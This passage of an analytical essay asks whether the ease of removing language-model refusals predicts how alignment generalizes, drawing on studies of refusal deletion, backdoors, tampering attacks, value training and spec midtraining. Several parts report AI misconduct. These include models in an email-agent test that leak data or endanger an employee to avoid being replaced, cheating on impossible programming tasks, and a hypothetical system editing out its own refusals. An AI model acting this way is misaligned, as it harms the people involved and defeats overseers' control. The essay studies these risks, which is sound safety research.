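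The pessimist has stronger evidence in how little else seems to change when refusals are removed. If a person's honesty were bound up with their work and friendships, no drug could remove it without affecting those too. In Arditi and colleagues' largest models, deleting the refusal direction barely changed scores on knowledge and arithmetic, which suggests that refusals had few ties to the rest of what those models do. But such tests would hardly register a change in goals. Researchers who tested for other changes sometimes found them, such as poorer moral judgement in Llama 3.1 and greater optimism in Fafuła's stock-picking models. The case for shallowness in the fourth sense therefore depends on what else changes when the refusals are removed, which cannot be inferred from the cost of the edit.

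## Whether removability tells us how alignment generalizes

The argument from low cost ends with the prediction that if safety is shallow, it will fail in situations unlike those the model was trained on. This prediction is about unaltered models, but most of the evidence for shallowness came from editing models or training them further.

A model's behaviour depends on both its input and its weights. Researchers test generalization by keeping the weights fixed and trying new inputs. Removing a behaviour means changing the weights until the model responds differently to the same inputs. The argument infers how behaviour changes with new inputs from how it changes with new weights, but behaviour can be stable under one kind of change and very sensitive to the other.

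For example, suppose that a model refuses whenever the score

*s* = *w* · *h*(*x*)

is above 0.5. Here *h*(*x*) is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for everything else, and *w* is a single weight equal to 1. This model refuses harmful requests it has never met, and anyone can remove all its refusals by setting *w* to zero.

Now suppose that another model has only memorized 1,000 harmful requests. Its score is

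*s* = *w*₁*m*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*m*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*m*₁₀₀₀(*x*)

where *m*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if *x* is the *i*th memorized request and 0 otherwise, and every weight is again 1. This model refuses no new requests at all, yet someone has to change 1,000 weights to remove its refusals. Real models are far more complicated, but in this comparison the refusals that are easier to remove are also the ones that generalize.

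### How the two properties come apart

Behaviours in real models also combine the two properties in different ways.

| | Easy to remove | Hard to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Appears on a wide range of inputs | Refusals of unfamiliar harmful requests | Ignorance of a subject filtered out of pretraining |
| Appears on a narrow range of inputs | Refusals that depend on the first words of the reply | A backdoor that needs its trigger |

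The chat models that Arditi and colleagues edited were probably not trained on the exact test requests they refused, so their refusals must have generalized to some extent. Yet the refusals were easy to delete. By contrast, the backdoors that survived safety training appeared only with their trigger.

Llama 2's refusals belong in both cells on the left because they covered many kinds of harmful request but often failed when the reply had to begin with harmful text. Whether a behaviour generalizes therefore depends on which new inputs we mean.

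These cases show that easy removal doesn't imply poor generalization. The two could still often occur together if whatever makes safety easy to remove also makes it fail in other ways.

### Systems that keep learning

A model's weights can change after its release. Developers update models, companies adapt them to their own work, and future systems may learn continuously from the tasks they perform. The model's behaviour then depends on inputs and weights that both change over time. If ordinary learning weakens refusals, safety can disappear without an attacker. To a user, this would look much like a failure to generalize, because the system would behave badly in a new situation.

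Easy removal alone doesn't make it likely that ordinary training will weaken refusals. An attacker chooses the change that weakens refusals most, while ordinary training changes the weights for other reasons. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and refusals weaken fastest when the weights move in one particular direction. A random step of length 1 typically moves the weights only about 1/√1,000,000,000, or roughly 1/32,000, along that direction. Refusals could therefore be very sensitive to a targeted change and almost unaffected by random ones.

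But ordinary training isn't random, and fine-tuning on harmless data has cost some models many of their refusals, so the risk is real.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) examined how well an influence on a model's general behavior lasts through later training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well and another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

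On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and on one test the copy trained on bad examples did better. When the copies acted as agents, the three average scores did not differ significantly.

The effects of the bad examples tended to disappear during the reasoning training, so later training can unintentionally remove an earlier influence. In this case, though, the influence that disappeared was harmful. The good examples may never have affected realistic tasks, so their lack of effect there isn't clear evidence that later training erodes good values.

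### A weak point that inputs can also reach

In the one-weight example, the score *w* · *h*(*x*) falls to zero if someone sets *w* to zero or if an unusual input makes *h*(*x*) zero. A behaviour that depends on a single internal signal may fail either way. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial text can weaken the same direction their edit deletes.

The two failures still differ, because changing the weights removes every refusal, while an unusual input gets past only the one it was meant for. Developers can also fix one failure without fixing the other. For example, extra training protected Llama 2 against harmful openings but not against fine-tuning.

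If the same weak points usually caused both failures, models whose safety is easy to remove should also fail more often on unusual inputs. No study seems to have compared ease of removal with ordinary generalization across a set of models. The closest is *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compares tampering attacks with attacks that change only the prompt.

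They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. Counting copies saved at different points in training and one model published by other researchers, they had 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test for the original model and for the best version from each of three methods.

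| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |

Of these three methods, representation rerouting held up best against prompts and random misdirection against tampering. A model can therefore resist unusual inputs very well and still lose nearly all its safeguards when someone changes its weights.

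Across all 65 models, however, some kinds of tampering were good predictors of which models were vulnerable to prompts. These included fine-tuning on harmless text, pruning (setting the less important weights to zero) and disturbing the activations. Harmless fine-tuning and pruning also predicted the results of an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the researchers who built the models.

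Deliberate fine-tuning on biology papers followed a different pattern from the other attacks. It recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models, so it gives a cautious upper estimate of what prompts can do. But that estimate can be far too high, as it was for representation rerouting. Accidental damage may therefore be a better guide to weakness on unusual inputs than deliberate removal. The argument from ease of removal relies mostly on deliberate removal.

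These models had lost access to knowledge, which is different from learning to refuse. Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between how well tampering worked and how well the same prompt attacks worked. They attribute this to the small number of models, and the success of tampering did correlate with that of a separate attack that unfolds over several messages. All of these prompts were also designed to break the model, whereas ordinary generalization concerns new situations that weren't.

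### Systems that could edit themselves

A system with access to its own weights could remove its own refusals. If the edit still cost only a few dollars, money would hardly be an obstacle. This is conjecture, because people chose and carried out the edits in the removal experiments.

The system would also need a reason to make the edit. Suppose it manages deliveries and a refusal prevents it from finishing on time. If harm affects its choices only through refusals, removing them would help it achieve its other goals. But if it cares about the harm itself, it has a reason to keep that concern, since losing it would probably lead to more harm later. Easy removal would therefore matter most for a system whose refusals weren't based on values.

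### Good conduct learned in one field

Testing generalization directly still requires training a model in some situations and then, without altering it, testing it in others. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this for a broad set of values in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, with criteria for scoring each reply.

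These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's usual mixture. A comparison model received only the usual mixture, with the same amount of compute. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of honesty, safety and helpfulness, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three showed a statistically significant decline.

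In a stricter test, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the researchers evaluated the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Health conversations don't teach a model how to handle impossible programming tasks, so it must have learned something more general.

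The reward mattered more than the conversations. Seven of the ten evaluations the researchers checked improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

The trained model also refused more often, in 23.9% of replies on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. More refusals could raise some scores without any change in wider values, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, which suggests that refusals alone don't explain its higher scores.

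Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested resistance to removal by fine-tuning a model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1, compared with a model that had received no reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
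| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The training did little to protect the behaviour that the fine-tuning directly targeted, since HealthBench scores fell almost as far as before. It did much more to stop bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. So good health advice remained fairly easy to remove, even though training on good conduct in health conversations had improved the model's behaviour elsewhere.

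The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traits, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning. A large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the model equally resistant.

They also suggest that alignment may generalize because it is "relatively low-dimensional", so that training a few broad traits improves many kinds of behaviour. This reverses the inference in the argument from low cost. Dimension also has yet another meaning here, the number of factors needed to describe how models differ across evaluations. The evidence for a single common factor is modest. Among earlier OpenAI models, the largest factor explained 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with roughly 15% to 21% expected by chance.

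### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

Anthropic researchers changed how a model generalized without changing its fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and trained them on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, which describes how a developer wants its model to behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of the desired behaviour.

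In their simplest experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples to have those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. Because the fine-tuning data were identical, nobody could have predicted from their size and cost how each model would generalize.

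The researchers then applied the method to safety. They trained two Qwen models to respond well in short conversations and tested them in a much harder situation. Each model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The table shows how often the models took such harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
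|---|---|---|
| Before the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on replies with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

This test measures wider values than refusing harmful requests, because nobody asked the model to take the harmful actions. To avoid them, the model had to accept its own replacement.

With the specification documents, Qwen2.5 also needed about 40 times less fine-tuning to reach a similar result, and Qwen3 needed 10 to 60 times less. We would not expect this if behaviour that takes little training to instil always generalized poorly. It is less clear whether the total amount of training fell, because the documents added 41 million tokens. With enough examples, fine-tuning Qwen3 on written reasoning alone also brought harmful actions close to zero.

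Explaining the rules helped too. Models trained on a specification of only rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons for the rules reduced the rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

Li and colleagues had better results than OpenAI had with its stories about AIs, perhaps because they trained on documents that explained the intended values and then on examples of good behaviour. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after its documents. In their post, Li and colleagues report no attempt to remove the values afterwards, so their results don't show whether values that generalize well also resist editing.

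Anthropic has also used AI agents to search for ways to make models safer. The best method they found for reducing deception still worked in test situations unlike the training data, including a multi-turn audit, and on a model 4.5 times larger.

### What models infer from a person's choices

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. It tested whether a model that sees someone's choices infers the values behind them or picks up on superficial features. For example, a patient might always choose doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that understood the patient's reasons would recommend a specialist who explains treatments thoroughly, while one that noticed only the doctors' field might recommend any family doctor.

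The researchers recreated this ambiguity in prompts. In the examples, a user always preferred an option that combined one value with one superficial feature, such as avoiding harm and formal language, to an option that combined another value with the opposite feature, such as justice and informal language. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style. The score was

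deep value generalization rate = (predictions that follow the value) / (all predictions)

A model that chose at random would score 0.5. The average across nine models was 0.30, so they followed the superficial feature 70% of the time. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25.

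In these prompts, the value and the feature explained the user's earlier choices equally well, so following the feature was not strictly an error. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to expect a model to choose the value. People who checked the scenarios were highly accurate, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so their accuracy doesn't show how people would do on the test itself. Models also did well when told which values the options expressed, which suggests that the hard part was inferring the value from the choices.

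The benchmark measures how well a model predicts someone else's values, not whether it refuses requests or what it values itself. An assistant could predict a patient's wishes perfectly without caring about them. The researchers also changed no weights, so there was no newly trained behaviour to remove. All nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and their scores may not hold for current models.

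The result still bears on whether simple concepts generalize well. When two rules fit the same examples, the one about style may be easier for a model to learn. Even if Millidge is right that pretraining teaches models a great deal about human values, a model could still learn the wrong lesson from a particular person's choices.

### Whether flawed values correct themselves

Another pessimistic argument, which doesn't depend on removal, extends Soares's point that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think. Training environments are never quite what their designers imagine, because labels contain mistakes, programs contain bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered.

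A model can become competent despite these problems. If engineers mean to train it on weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it still learns something useful. It can even become cleverer by learning to deceive a grader. Instilling the intended values requires much more precise training. If human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the model learns to be agreeable. A sincere model might score worse, because it would sometimes tell raters things they didn't want to hear.

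On this view, the problem starts in the training data, before the model is given any unfamiliar input. A tendency to learn simple rules doesn't solve it, because the simplest rule that earns the highest score may not be the one the developers intended.

Suppose a model wrongly learns during training that answers to problems with logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. If it later relies on this habit while designing a bridge, its calculations will contradict each other or its simulated bridge will collapse. Either failure is evidence that the answer was wrong, so the model can trace the mistake and correct it.

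Suppose training has taught a model to be kind, but also to enjoy making people depend on it. The model may notice this second desire, but it won't find out from a failed calculation that the desire is wrong. Whether it tries to change the desire depends on what else it wants. A model that wanted the values its developers intended would have a reason to correct the flaw, but developers would first have to instil that desire and make it strong enough to outweigh the flawed one.

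All of this would still hold if safety were hard to remove. Durability could make matters worse, because developers would find flawed values harder to correct. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that methods for entrenching good character in a model could also entrench bad character.

The best reply is that an AI may not need exactly human values to behave safely. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes this case against the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It accepts that present systems may behave well because of a mix of strange drives, but argues that if such a mix can produce today's level of safe generalization, a similar one could plausibly do as well or better in more powerful systems. Image classifiers, for example, sort pictures in ways that people don't and can be fooled by slightly altered images, but they may still be reliable enough.

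The experiment with health conversations gives this reply some support. An imperfect reward in one field improved behaviour in several others, so training may not have to be as precise as the pessimists assume to produce good conduct. But OpenAI designed both the reward and some of the evaluations, and a mistake common to both wouldn't lower the scores.

How reliable an AI needs to be also depends on who chooses the situations it faces. A classifier processes whatever pictures people give it, while an AI that makes plans partly chooses its next situation. One that liked people to depend on it could seek out lonely users and prolong their conversations. A small flaw in its values could then affect far more of its behaviour than tests on ordinary conversations would suggest.
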